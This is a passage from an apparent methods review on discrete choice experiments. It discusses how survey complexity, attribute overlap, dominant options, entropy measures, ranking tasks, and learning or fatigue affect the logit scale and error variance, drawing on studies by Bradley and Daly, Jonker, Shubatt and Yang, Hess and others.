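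Conlon and colleagues allowed tastes to vary between respondents and still obtained a much lower scale with seven attributes, so differences in taste are unlikely to account for the whole drop. However, their model assumed that a person's tastes for different attributes were unrelated.

A survey with fewer attributes is not necessarily more informative, even if extra attributes make people's choices noisier. Contu describes a comparison of 44 survey designs by Louviere and others, in which designs with more attributes and levels produced less consistent choices but were statistically more efficient, meaning that each answer could reveal more about tastes.

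### Accuracy and the amount of information

Conlon and colleagues themselves drew a different conclusion from the yogurt data, namely that the amount of information did not affect how accurately people chose. They measured accuracy in two ways. One compares the probability of choosing the best option with random guessing:

accuracy = (P(best) − 1/J) / (1 − 1/J)

One measure equals 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who always picks the best of the J options. The other uses utilities instead of probabilities, so choosing the second-best yogurt lowers the score only slightly if it is almost as good as the best.

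Conlon and colleagues calculated the probability and utility measures for a consumer with average tastes in each of the 56 tasks. They then regressed both on the number of mental steps and on three measures of how the yogurts compared. Ten more steps changed the probability measure by −0.005 and the utility measure by 0.002, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero. All three comparison measures had significant effects. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people can see how much there is to read and make more effort accordingly, but do not adjust enough when the trade-offs are difficult. They did not test this explanation directly.

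The result is compatible with both options and attributes affecting the scale. A count of mental steps combines an extra yogurt and extra attributes into one measure, although they affected the scale differently. As the number of steps in the table rises from 17 to 125, the average scale drops, recovers and then declines slightly. A straight line fitted to this pattern can be nearly flat even though the scale varies a great deal.

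Accuracy depends on the utilities as well as the noise, even after the correction for guessing. In the earlier example, where the best option was 2.20 ahead of all the others, corrected accuracy is 0.80 with two options, 0.73 with three and 0.53 with seven, although the scale is 1 in each case. Conlon and colleagues chose these measures to compare how well people choose from sets of different sizes. The measures are better than the scale for that purpose, but they cannot show whether an additional option has made people noisier.

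Dellaert, Donkers and van Soest (2012), in *Complexity effects in choice experiments-based models*, found that complexity affected consumers' decision strategies and systematic utilities as well as the error. If respondents with seven attributes to read ignore some of them, the coefficients of the ignored attributes shrink, and part of this change will appear as noise in a model that allows only the scale to change.

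### Willingness to pay and welfare

Ignoring attributes also affects estimated willingness to pay, which is an attribute's coefficient divided by the price coefficient. Noise alone should not change this ratio, so the apple buyers would pay 20 kroner more for organic apples whatever the scale. If half of them stopped looking at the price and only the price coefficient halved, the estimate would rise to 40 kroner.

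Experiments that vary the amount of information give mixed results on whether complexity changes willingness to pay. Caussade and colleagues found no systematic effect, as one would expect if complexity only added noise. Chung and colleagues found that the numbers of options and tasks could change it. *Identifying the Influence of Stated Choice Design Dimensionality on Willingness to Pay* (Hensher, 2004) found that car commuters in Sydney placed a higher average value on saving travel time when the survey gave them more items to process. Contu reports a comparison by Rose and others in which more options raised this value in Australia and Taiwan but lowered it in Chile. A change in willingness to pay suggests that complexity has changed people's tastes or how they use the information, though it can also result from fitting a constant scale to tasks with unequal noise.

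Some other welfare estimates, which put a money value on a change such as opening a new nature reserve, do depend on the scale. In the logit model, the expected value of a set of options is

ln(Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ)) / (μβ)

where β is the utility of one dollar, and where the formula leaves out a constant that cancels in comparisons. Suppose tourists can choose between two equally attractive reserves and a third, just as attractive, opens. The expected gain per trip is ln(3/2)/(μβ). If β is 0.04, this is about $10 at a scale of 1 and $20 at a scale of 0.5.

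The gain doubles because the model treats the error as part of what the tourist values, and with more noise the best of three draws is, on average, further above the best of two. If a complex survey halves the scale and the analyst ignores this, the new reserve will appear worth twice as much as it would in a simpler survey of the same people. The extra $10 is real only if the error reflects preferences that the researcher did not observe. An analyst who believes the survey's complexity caused the error should leave the $10 out.

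### Ranking as repeated choice

Researchers can get more information from a set of options by asking respondents to rank them all. A ranking of nine options is equivalent to eight choices, starting with the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on down to a choice between the last two. The exploded logit model multiplies the logit probabilities of these choices. If respondents make all of them with equal care, the scale should be the same at every rank.

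Bradley and Daly, in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, tested this with about 300 bus commuters in Stockholm. Interviewers visited them at home and ran separate experiments on service levels, bus stop facilities and the buses themselves. In each experiment, an interviewer placed a card describing the best possible service at one end of a metre stick and a card describing the worst at the other. The commuter then arranged nine more cards between them in order of preference. Bradley and Daly fixed the scale of the first choice at 1 and estimated the others:

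| Rank chosen | Cards left | Service levels | Bus stops | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

At a scale of 0.24, the standard deviation of the error is about four times that of the first choice. Someone who would pick the better of two cards 90% of the time at the top of the ranking would do so only 63% of the time at the bottom. The seven extra parameters raised the log-likelihood by 88, 69 and 117 in the three experiments, so the likelihood-ratio statistics were at least 138, compared with a 5% threshold of 14.1.

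The amount of information to compare cannot explain this decline, because the noise grew as the number of cards fell from nine to two. Bradley and Daly had expected people to take more care over the best options than the worst, which seems reasonable, since a commuter has little reason to think hard about which of two poor bus services is better. Ranking is harder than choosing a single favourite, and the additional answers are of lower quality.

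Treating all the ranks as equally reliable also distorted the estimated tastes. With a constant scale, commuters appeared to value avoiding a change of buses about as much as a 20% shorter journey, and this estimate became 2.3 times as large when each rank had its own scale.

To check that the method itself had not produced the decline, Bradley and Daly simulated rankings with constant error variance and analysed them in the same way. None of the estimated scales differed significantly from 1. However, they simulated only Gumbel errors. With a different distribution, the successive choices in a ranking would no longer follow the logit formula exactly, and the estimated scale could change from rank to rank even if the error variance did not.

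Tastes also seem to have varied between ranks. When Bradley and Daly estimated a completely separate model for each rank, the log-likelihood rose by another 108 to 180, a significant improvement even after allowing for the 30 to 42 extra parameters. Perhaps commuters used one set of criteria to find the best service and another to sort the poor ones. The scales in the table may therefore reflect some changes in taste as well as noise.

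### Attributes left out of the survey

The obvious way to reduce complexity is to describe the options with fewer attributes. Chintakayala and colleagues mention the objection that a very simple survey may leave out things that matter to people's decisions. If those things still influence the answers, their effect becomes part of the error, and the simpler survey may be noisier than the one it replaced.

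This certainly happens with real purchases, since a shopper can see whether an apple is bruised even if the researcher has no data on bruises. In a hypothetical survey, the respondent doesn't see the missing attribute either. It cancels out if respondents assume it is the same for every option, as Conlon and colleagues asked theirs to do. If respondents guess at it instead and their guesses vary, it adds noise. If the scale is 1 and the guesses have the same variance as the original error, the effective scale would fall to about 0.71.

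Islam, Louviere and Burke (2007), in *Modeling the Effects of Including/Excluding Attributes in Choice Experiments*, tested what happens when attributes are missing. They created 32 versions of a survey about delivered pizzas and another 32 about packaged juice. Brand and price appeared in every version, and the type of juice appeared in every juice version. Seven other attributes appeared in only some versions. They assigned 18 students to each version, and each student said whether they would buy each of 32 products, shown one at a time.

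Leaving out any one of the seven pizza attributes raised the scale, as did leaving out any one of the juice attributes except one, so the students were more consistent when they had less information. If they were guessing at the missing attributes, their guesses added less noise than they avoided by having less to consider.

The omissions did change the value of some products. Students were less likely to buy a juice when the survey omitted its percentage of real juice, perhaps because they assumed it was low. They were more likely to buy when the survey omitted information about added sugar, pack size or the type of packaging. For pizzas, leaving out information about salads appeared to make a purchase less likely in a model with random tastes but no scale function, but this effect disappeared once the scale could vary. Islam and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers also mistook differences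 in scale for a tendency to mark down products with missing information.

The objection therefore holds for bias, but this experiment does not support it for noise. Islam and colleagues warn against leaving out attributes that may be essential, even though including them makes choices more variable. For example, Contu cites a study by Pedersen and others in which adding a price lowered the scale when respondents had to choose one of the options, but a survey without a price cannot measure willingness to pay.

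The gain in consistency may also be smaller than it looks, because Islam and colleagues could not separate variation within each student's answers from differences between students. Students shown fewer attributes had fewer things to disagree about, so some of the rise in the scale may have come from greater agreement between them.

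## Attribute overlap, trade-offs and near-ties

A task's difficulty also depends on how its options compare. Researchers may call two options similar because they share some attribute levels, because every difference between them is small, or because they are worth about the same overall. A dominant option may closely resemble its rival on every attribute and still be the obvious choice.

Suppose a tenant would pay €100 more a month for any one of these: ten extra square metres, a commute ten minutes shorter, or five square metres of balcony. Apartment A costs €900 a month, has 50 m² and no balcony, and is 20 minutes from work. Apartment B has an original version and four altered ones. The last column assumes a scale of 1 and counts €100 as one unit of utility.

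| Apartment B | Rent | Size | Commute | Balcony | Value relative to A | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | €1,100 | 70 m² | 30 min | 10 m² | +€100 | 73% |
| Shared levels | €900 | 50 m² | 30 min | 10 m² | +€100 | 73% |
| Small differences | €1,000 | 60 m² | 25 min | 5 m² | +€50 | 62% |
| Dominance | €880 | 52 m² | 18 min | 2 m² | +€100 | 73% |
| Equal value | €1,200 | 70 m² | 30 min | 10 m² | €0 | 50% |

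Each change can make the choice easier or harder. When rent and size are the same, the tenant only has to weigh a balcony against a longer commute. But someone who usually takes the cheaper apartment has to think about attributes they normally ignore. Halving all the differences makes the better apartment harder to identify, though it also halves the loss from choosing the worse one.

In the dominance version, the tenant doesn't need to know what a balcony is worth, because B is better in every respect. But the tenant may overlook small advantages or wonder what is wrong with B. When the apartments are equal in value, the tenant may spend a long time looking for the better one, or may see that the choice makes no difference and toss a coin.

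With a constant scale, B is equally likely to be chosen in the original, shared-level and dominance versions, because it is worth €100 more in all three. If real tenants choose B more often in one version than in another, total value cannot be the reason.

### Experiments with overlap

Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, randomly assigned 3,320 Dutch adults to five versions of a health survey. Each version had 21 tasks in which respondents chose the better of two health states. Each state had one of five levels on each of five attributes: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. In three versions, the two states always had the same level on three of the five attributes. Some versions also used colour, either to highlight the attributes that differed or to show severity in shades of purple.

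| Overlap | Colour | Estimated scale | Dropped out during the tasks | "I could easily choose" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | none | 0.75 | 13.7% | 3.9 |
| No | shades of purple | 0.76 | 9.8% | 4.1 |
| Yes | none | 1.00 | 9.6% | 4.4 |
| Yes | differences highlighted | 1.23 | 8.2% | 4.2 |
| Yes | shades of purple | 1.25 | 7.3% | 4.4 |

Overlap alone raised the scale by 33%. Respondents who would have picked the better of two states 75% of the time without overlap would pick it 81% of the time with overlap, and 86% with both overlap and shades of purple. Colour alone reduced dropout but did not improve consistency. The comparison may understate the effect of overlap, because the versions with overlap kept more of the people who were close to quitting, and these people may answer less consistently.

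The model allowed tastes to vary between respondents, so having fewer attributes to disagree about is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But overlap may have changed which attributes respondents attended to. In a related article, Jonker reported that respondents attended to three of the five attributes when the survey had either overlap or colour, and to four when it had both. Some of the apparent rise in scale may therefore come from attributes that respondents would otherwise have ignored. Jonker and colleagues also found that overlap reduced the weight on the first and last attributes in the list. Allowing average tastes to differ between versions hardly changed their estimates of scale.

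Colour may also encourage shortcuts. In interviews with Australian adults for *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, participants said colours helped them spot matching attributes. Some skipped rows in which the colours matched, and some chose by counting colours, which can produce very consistent answers without much thought about health.

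Two other randomised experiments found much smaller effects from overlap. Maddala, Phillips and Johnson (2003), in *An experiment on simplifying conjoint analysis designs for measuring preferences*, surveyed 353 people about HIV tests with six attributes. Making the options equal on about two of the six attributes did not significantly improve consistency or reduce perceived difficulty or fatigue, although several results pointed in the expected direction. Bridges, Prior and colleagues (2013), in *Overlap and the Efficiency of Discrete-Choice Experiments*, gave 504 American adults a survey about genetic research with overlap and another 504 a version without it. The coefficients were 1.06 times as large with overlap (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.18).

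The amount of overlap may explain the difference. The genetics survey had six attributes with three levels each and used every pairing of levels. If all pairings were equally common, two attributes matched in an average task, as in the HIV survey. Jonker and colleagues held three of five attributes equal, and their attributes had more levels to distinguish. They suspect that the best amount of overlap is between the HIV survey's and their own. The survey software company Sawtooth Software reports in its guide *How to Level Up Your Next Conjoint Analysis Project* that in 2024 Chrzan and Yardley also found less response error with overlap.

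According to Danthurebandara and colleagues, two earlier papers measured complexity by the number of attributes that vary between options: Mazzotta and Opaluch's *Decision Making When Choices Are Complex* (1995) and Dellaert, Brazell and Louviere's *The Effect of Attribute Variation on Consumer Choice Consistency*. Mazzotta and Opaluch found strong support for the economist Ronald Heiner's idea that some decisions are too hard for people to make well. They also found signs that people switch to rules of thumb, which would change the coefficients as well as the noise. Dellaert and colleagues expected choices to become less consistent when attribute differences grow but average differences in utility stay the same, and illustrated this with prices.

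### The cost of overlap

If two apartments have the same rent, the tenant's choice reveals nothing about how much rent matters. In a two-option logit, the information that one answer provides about an attribute's coefficient is proportional to

μ² P(1 − P)(x₁ − x₂)²

where P is the probability of choosing option 1, and x₁ and x₂ are the two levels of the attribute. When the levels are equal, the last factor is zero.

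This allows a rough estimate of whether overlap yields more information overall. When three of five attributes match, each attribute differs in only 40% of the tasks on average. Information rises with the square of the scale, so the scale would have to increase by 58% to make up for the loss. The 33% increase that Jonker and colleagues obtained from overlap alone would leave about 71% of the original information, while the 67% increase from overlap with shades of purple would raise it to about 111%. The calculation ignores the lower dropout rate. It also ignores that options with fewer differences tend to be closer in value, which makes each answer more informative.

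In the genetics survey, the efficiency lost to overlap clearly outweighed the gain. Bridges and colleagues calculated in advance that the version with overlap would be two-thirds as efficient as the version without it. Once the answers were in, the version without overlap was still 1.21 times as efficient. Johnson, Ozdemir and Phillips (2010) reached a similar conclusion about HIV testing in *Effects of simplifying choice tasks on estimates of taste heterogeneity*. The efficiency gained from having little overlap more than compensated for any extra measurement error.

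Overlap can still provide information that a survey would otherwise miss. If a tenant always takes the cheaper apartment, their choices show how they value commuting time only when the rents are equal. Jonker and colleagues argue for overlap partly because it forces respondents to consider the less important attributes.

Researchers can also take the shared attributes out of the task. In *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment*, patients compared three treatments on five of eight attributes at a time. The other three appeared above the task, each with the same level for every treatment, such as a risk of 0%. Respondents then have less to read in the task itself and are told what to assume about the remaining attributes.

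### A theory of trade-offs

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, offer a theory of why some comparisons are harder than others. They start from two postulates:

- If the difference in value stays the same, options are easier to compare when their attributes are more similar.
- Options are easiest to compare when one dominates the other.

In their model, a person doesn't see directly which option is better but receives a noisy signal about it. The more precise the signal, the more often the person picks the better option. When options have several attributes, the precision is an increasing function of the ratio

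r = |V₁ − V₂| / Σₖ |βₖ(x₁ₖ − x₂ₖ)|

The numerator of r is the difference in total value. The denominator is the sum of the absolute differences on each attribute, weighted by importance, so advantages and disadvantages don't cancel. If one option dominates, nothing cancels in the numerator either, so r is 1. If the advantages and disadvantages balance exactly, r is 0.

Shubatt and Yang illustrate the idea with phone plans. Plan y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte, plan x costs $11 plus $3.45, and plan x′ costs $32 plus $1.60. For someone who uses 12 gigabytes a month, x is $11.95 cheaper than y, and x′ is $13.15 cheaper than y. But x almost dominates y, because its only disadvantage is a monthly fee five cents higher, and r is 0.99. To see that x′ is cheaper than y, the customer has to weigh $21.05 more in fees against $34.20 less in data charges, and r is only 0.24. The theory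 therefore predicts more mistakes in choosing between x′ and y than between x and y, although x′ would save the customer more money.

For the apartments, r is 0.14 in the original version, 0.33 with shared levels, 1 with dominance and 0 with equal value. It stays at 0.14 when all the differences halve, because the numerator and denominator shrink together. In the constant-scale logit, by contrast, halving the differences lowers B's probability from 73% to 62%. Taken literally, the theory implies that people would make mistakes just as often if every difference shrank to a few cents, which is hard to believe.

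A simple version of the theory fits into the heteroscedastic logit. If the log odds of choosing the better option are proportional to r, the scale is inversely proportional to the denominator, so large differences that cancel out add noise. DeShazo and Fermo's finding that error variance rises with the variation of attribute levels is consistent with this. But this version seems to overstate the effect. Reducing the number of differing attributes from five to two, as Jonker and colleagues did, should multiply the scale by 2.5 if the remaining differences stay the same size. The scale actually rose by a factor of 1.33 without colour and at most 1.67 with it.

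Shubatt and Yang tested the theory on three large sets of choices between two options: goods with several attributes, lotteries, and payments at different dates. They set the value of each good, so they could tell when someone had picked the worse one without estimating tastes. With these goods, people made errors more than four times as often in the problems with the lowest r as in those with the highest. People also answered repeated problems less consistently and reported more uncertainty when r was low.

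Some of this would happen even with constant noise, since r tends to be low when the options are close in value. But the theory explained much of the variation that existing models missed. It accounted for 70% of the predictable variation in choices between goods and over 90% for lotteries and payments. The evidence is strongest for lotteries and payments, where the theory outperformed the leading models by 10% to 22%. For goods, it was also more flexible than the leading model, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. The theory is consistent with the lottery experiment described at the start, in which hardly anyone wavered over a difference of half a token when one lottery was dominant.

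With more than two options, difficult trade-offs can bias choices as well as add noise. Suppose a third apartment is identical to A except for a higher rent, so it is plainly worse than A but hard to compare with B. In Shubatt and Yang's model, knowing that A is better than the third apartment raises tenants' opinion of A, so some switch from B to A. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect. A single scale for the whole task cannot produce it, because changing the scale never changes which option is most likely to be chosen.

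### Dominant options

Tasks with a dominant option are common unless researchers remove them. Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017), in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences*, counted them among all possible tasks with two options and four levels per attribute. One option is at least as good as the other on every attribute in 72% of tasks with two attributes, 47% with three and 30% with four.

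Bliemer and colleagues give two reasons why such tasks have a high scale. People make fewer mistakes when they don't have to make a trade-off. Differences in taste also stop mattering, as long as everyone agrees on which levels are better. Tenants who love balconies and tenants who hate commuting may disagree about the original apartment B, but all of them should prefer the dominant version. In a model that gives everyone the same tastes, this agreement looks like a fall in noise even if each tenant is only as consistent as before.

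To measure the effect, they asked 360 people to choose between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. Each person answered 16 tasks from two of four designs, which had different shares of tasks with a dominant route. A constant-scale logit for each design gave these estimates, in Australian dollars:

| Tasks with a dominant route | Coefficient per minute | Coefficient per dollar | Value of an hour saved |
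|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.385 | −2.66 | $8.68 |
| 63% | −0.256 | −1.51 | $10.17 |
| 25% | −0.183 | −1.18 | $9.31 |
| 0% | −0.143 | −1.17 | $7.33 |

The coefficients were more than twice as large when every task had a dominant route as when none did. An analyst who didn't look at the tasks might conclude that the first group had answered much more carefully. The value of an hour also changed, which a uniform change in scale would not cause.

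The effect of dominance is clearer in simulated answers, where the true coefficients are known. In random designs where about 70% of the tasks had a dominant route, the estimated cost coefficient was −2.14 or −2.24 instead of the true −1.20, but the estimated value of an hour was off by only 5% or 6%. Designs without dominant routes gave cost coefficients between −1.17 and −1.19.

If every task has a dominant option and everyone chooses it, the logit coefficients have no best estimate, since larger ones always fit better. The first row of the table exists only because respondents mistakenly chose a dominated route 75 times, in about 2.8% of the tasks that included one. When Bliemer and colleagues excluded the 51 people responsible, the exponent that relates dominance to scale in their model rose from 0.055 to 0.540. The apparent effect of dominance therefore depends heavily on how an analyst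 treats a few careless or unusual answers.

Many researchers include a dominant option to test attention. The diabetes survey included one such question outside the experimental design, in addition to its 12 ordinary tasks. Bliemer and colleagues recommend avoiding dominant options when designing a survey, but in existing data they would keep tasks that contain them and let the scale vary with dominance.

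### Entropy as a measure of complexity

Swait and Adamowicz chose entropy for their tests of constant scale because they wanted one number that would summarise the complexity of a task. The measure comes from information theory. For a task with J options, it is

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of choosing option j. Entropy is zero if one option is certain to be chosen and reaches its maximum, ln J, if all are equally likely. With two options, a 90–10 split gives 0.33 and an even split gives 0.69. Four equally likely options give 1.39. The measure thus rises both with the number of options and with how close they are in utility.

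The model first calculates the p's from the taste coefficients with the scale set to 1. It then turns the entropy into a scale,

μ = exp(θ₁H + θ₂H²)

and uses this scale to calculate the final choice probabilities. The squared term lets the scale fall and then rise. Swait and Adamowicz expected error variance to be low in easy tasks, higher when people face real trade-offs, and low again when the options are nearly equal.

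Of the eight data sets in which entropy had a significant effect, four had the highest estimated variance at intermediate entropy. In the other four, the variance fell as entropy rose. The published coefficients imply the following scales:

| Data set | Options | Entropy at lowest scale | Lowest scale | Scale at maximum entropy | Variance over the observed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurt | 3 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 11.3 | falls |
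| Commuting in São Paulo | 7 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 1.20 | rises, then falls |
| Couriers | 9 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 3.27 | rises, then falls |
| Apartments | 3 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 2.41 | rises, then falls |
| Moose hunting sites | 3 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 3.47 | falls |
| Orange juice | 4 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 3.40 | rises, then falls |
| Camp sites, Atlantic | 6 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 1.35 | falls |
| Camp sites, West | 6 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 1.21 | falls |

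The first three data sets record real choices and the rest come from surveys. All eight curves have the same shape, with θ₁ negative and θ₂ positive. Swait and Adamowicz suggest that the variance fell throughout in four of them because those studies contained no simple tasks. In all eight, scale is highest at maximum entropy, so if entropy measures difficulty, people chose most consistently in the hardest tasks.

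For orange juice, θ₁ is −3.225 and θ₂ is 2.963. The scale is 1 at zero entropy, 0.42 at an entropy of 0.54, and 3.40 at the maximum of ln 4. The standard deviation of the error is therefore about eight times as large at the low point as at the maximum. To see what this means for choices, suppose one juice is better than three others that are equally good:

| Best juice's share at scale 1 | Entropy | Scale | Best juice's share in the entropy model |
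|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.07 | 0.82 | 97% |
| 86.5% | 0.54 | 0.42 | 53% |
| 70% | 0.94 | 0.66 | 55% |
| 50% | 1.24 | 1.76 | 70% |
| 30% | 1.38 | 3.29 | 43% |
| 25% | 1.39 | 3.40 | 25% |

Between the second row and the fourth, the best juice's lead in systematic utility shrinks from 2.96 to 1.10, yet its share grows from 53% to 70%. It is hard to see why shoppers would choose the best juice more reliably when its lead is smaller. One possible explanation is that juices far apart in average utility also differ in ways that shoppers disagree about. Swait and Adamowicz acknowledge that their model assumes the same tastes for everyone, and that some of the effect on scale may be due to differences in taste. The pattern may also arise because the quadratic exponent is the wrong functional form.

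### Does entropy measure difficulty?

Entropy reflects some of the difficulty people experience when choosing. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* found that respondents' ratings of difficulty depended partly on how similar the options were in utility, but that the usual measures of complexity did not fully explain the ratings. Choices that feel harder are not necessarily noisier, however.

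Entropy is calculated from the same coefficients that it then rescales. With two options, both entropy and the final choice probability depend only on the difference in systematic utility. As long as a larger difference always raises the better option's probability, a model with constant error variance and a differently shaped error distribution could produce the same probabilities. A significant θ may then mean only that the errors do not follow a Gumbel distribution. With more options, entropy still adds no information about the task beyond the utilities already in the model.

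Entropy is therefore the same for tasks with equal utilities but different trade-offs. In the apartment example, it is 0.58 in the original, shared-level and dominance versions, while Shubatt and Yang's ratio differs in each. Bliemer and colleagues give the example of two routes that cost the same and take 10 and 11 minutes. A logit predicts nearly equal shares, so entropy is close to its maximum even though the choice requires no trade-off.

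Options with equal systematic utility can still differ in ways the survey doesn't record. Two apartments can be worth the same on paper, for example, and still appeal very differently to each tenant. Swait and Adamowicz expect error variance to fall when options are nearly equal, because the options are similar, but the errors would shrink only if the options were also alike in those unrecorded ways.

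A near-tie also provides very little information about noise, because accuracy is already close to chance and can fall only slightly further. Reliably telling a scale of 1 from a scale of 0.5 would take about 6,000 answers if two options differed by 0.10 in utility, but only a few dozen if they differed by 2.20. In an exact tie, the scale has no effect on the choice shares, so the estimate of 3.40 for orange juice at maximum entropy is an extrapolation from other tasks. Bliemer and colleagues' expectation that tasks with identical options have a very low scale can't be tested with choices from those tasks either. People do choose at random between identical options, but the logit predicts this at any scale.

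Split answers can therefore come from a near-tie, where neither option is much better, or from a noisy task, where one option is clearly better but people often miss it. Asking the same question again doesn't help, because people will change their answers about half the time in either case. Improving one option by a known amount does. Suppose the landlord of the better apartment lowers the rent by €100, which adds one unit of utility:

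| Task | Difference in utility | Scale | Share choosing the better apartment | Share after the rent cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 0.10 | 1 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Noisy task | 2.20 | 0.05 | 52.7% | 54.0% |

Tenants respond strongly to the rent cut in the near-tie but very little in the noisy task. The test assumes that the cut doesn't make the apartments easier to compare, which is more plausible if they still have different advantages afterwards. A more direct approach is to assign the values in advance, as Shubatt and Yang did, and compare tasks with the same difference in value but different trade-offs. Differences in accuracy between those tasks can't be due to some being closer to a tie.

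## Learning and fatigue over a sequence of choices

Respondents may answer the same task more consistently near the start of a survey than near the end, or the other way round. Learning is a rise in scale over the sequence, as respondents come to understand the questions or their own preferences. Fatigue is a fall in scale, as their attention or motivation declines. Boredom counts as fatigue here. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) point out in *Not bored yet* that boredom and fatigue can have very similar effects on the results and that researchers cannot distinguish them in practice.

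A flat scale does not rule out learning or fatigue. If practice raises a respondent's scale by 2% per task while tiredness lowers it by 2%, neither effect is visible in the choices. The effects can also cancel out between people. Suppose half the respondents start at a scale of 0.5 and end at 1, while the other half go from 1 to 0.5. If the better option's utility is higher by 2.20, the first half pick it 75% of the time at the start and 90% at the end, and the second half do the reverse. The average is 82.5% both times, although every respondent's noise has doubled or halved.

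### Learning the task and discovering preferences

Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, separate two kinds of learning. Institutional learning means finding out how a real or hypothetical market works, which in a survey includes learning to read the tasks. Value learning means finding out how much one cares about the good. Someone who has never thought about paying to protect a rare fish may have a lot of value learning to do. The economist Charles Plott went further and proposed, in his discovered preference hypothesis, that people form stable preferences through practice and repetition and may not show them in their first choices.

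The two kinds of learning should affect the coefficients differently. Respondents who get better at reading the tasks make fewer slips, so all the coefficients grow by the same factor. Respondents who discover that they mind changing trains more than they thought give that attribute more weight relative to the others. The difference is less clear in practice, because people who are still working out what they want may also answer inconsistently, in which case value learning can also raise the scale of all the coefficients.

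Repetition can improve consistency even without feedback. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), participants chose from the same menus of risky options up to five times without feedback, and their choices became more consistent. By the fifth time, the vast majority made at most one choice that conflicted with a stable ranking of the options. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025) reports a smaller improvement over 22 rounds of risky decisions. The average score on a consistency index, where 1 means perfectly consistent, rose from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second. Preferences also differed between the halves, so participants did more than reduce their errors.

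Learning can also remove biases. Hess and colleagues describe a study in which Bateman and others repeatedly asked people whether they would pay a stated amount for an environmental good. At first the answers depended on amounts mentioned earlier, a bias called anchoring. After several valuations the bias disappeared.

### Bradley and Daly's train survey

Much of the concern about fatigue comes from one data set. Bradley and Daly analysed a survey for Dutch Railways in which 234 people chose between train services. Interview software created nine services for each person, described by fare, travel time, number of transfers and comfort, and offered them in pairs. The first pair was a warm-up with a dominant option, and the others followed in random order until the software could infer the respondent's full ranking. Nearly everyone answered between 10 and 16 questions.

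Bradley and Daly grouped the later positions and set the scale for the second and third questions at 1. The last column shows how often a respondent would pick the better service if its lead in utility were always 2.20:

| Question | Estimated scale | Share choosing the better service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dominant option) | 3.10 | over 99% |
| 2–3 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 4–5 | 0.76 | 84% |
| 6–7 | 0.71 | 83% |
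| 8–9 | 0.66 | 81% |
| 10–11 | 0.57 | 78% |
| 12–13 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 14 and later | 0.36 | 69% |

The decline in scale is large, and leaving out the warm-up question did not noticeably change it. A likelihood-ratio test rejected constant scale at the 5% level, with a statistic of 108 against a threshold of 14.1. The estimated value of an hour's travel hardly changed, from 11.60 guilders with constant scale to 11.24 with varying scale, as expected if only the noise had increased.

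Bradley and Daly tested for changing tastes by giving each position in the sequence its own coefficients. The 45 extra parameters raised the log-likelihood by 33, which they did not consider significant. However, the likelihood-ratio statistic is twice that, 66, slightly above the 5% threshold of 61.7, so tastes may have changed a little too. They recommended asking no more than about ten questions in one experiment.

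The design of the survey may explain part of the decline. Hess and colleagues suggest that respondents became tired or bored because the same nine services kept reappearing. The way the software selected pairs could also have contributed. If a traveller prefers service A to B and B to C, it follows that they prefer A to C. The software probably skipped such pairs, since it usually took only about 13 questions to rank the nine services. The last pairs would then tend to contain services that the traveller ranked close together.

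Bradley and Daly assumed in their model that everyone had the same tastes, so the model could not fully account for such personal near-ties and may have treated them as noise. They checked their method with simulated answers and found no decline in scale. But they kept the original pairs, so the check could not detect a problem with how the software had chosen them.

### Five surveys in random order

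Hess and colleagues tested whether the decline was general by analysing nine samples from five transport surveys in the United States, Britain, Denmark and Australia. Each respondent answered 8 to 16 tasks in random order, so late tasks were no harder on average than early ones.

They ran six tests. For the first three, they estimated one set of taste coefficients for the whole survey and a separate scale for each position. They checked whether the separate scales improved the fit, whether the scales followed a trend, and whether willingness to pay changed. For the other three, they estimated a separate model at each position. They compared the fit with that of the simpler models and looked for trends in the fit and, after dividing out the scale, in each coefficient.

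The first two tests used both an ordinary logit and a mixed logit, which allows tastes to vary between respondents. The table shows the average estimated scale in the second half of each survey divided by the average in the first half. A ratio above 1 means respondents became more consistent.

| Sample | People | Tasks | Ratio, ordinary logit | Ratio, mixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll road, sample 1 | 1,563 | 8 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
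| Atlanta toll road, sample 2 | 1,146 | 8 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| Atlanta toll road, sample 3 | 1,110 | 8 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| British rail travel and safety | 397 | 15 | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Danish commuters | 472 | 8 | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | 8 | 1.04 | 1.56 |
| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.12 | 1.28 |
| Sydney non-commuters | 205 | 16 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Second Australian city, commuters | 304 | 16 | 1.23 | 1.35 |

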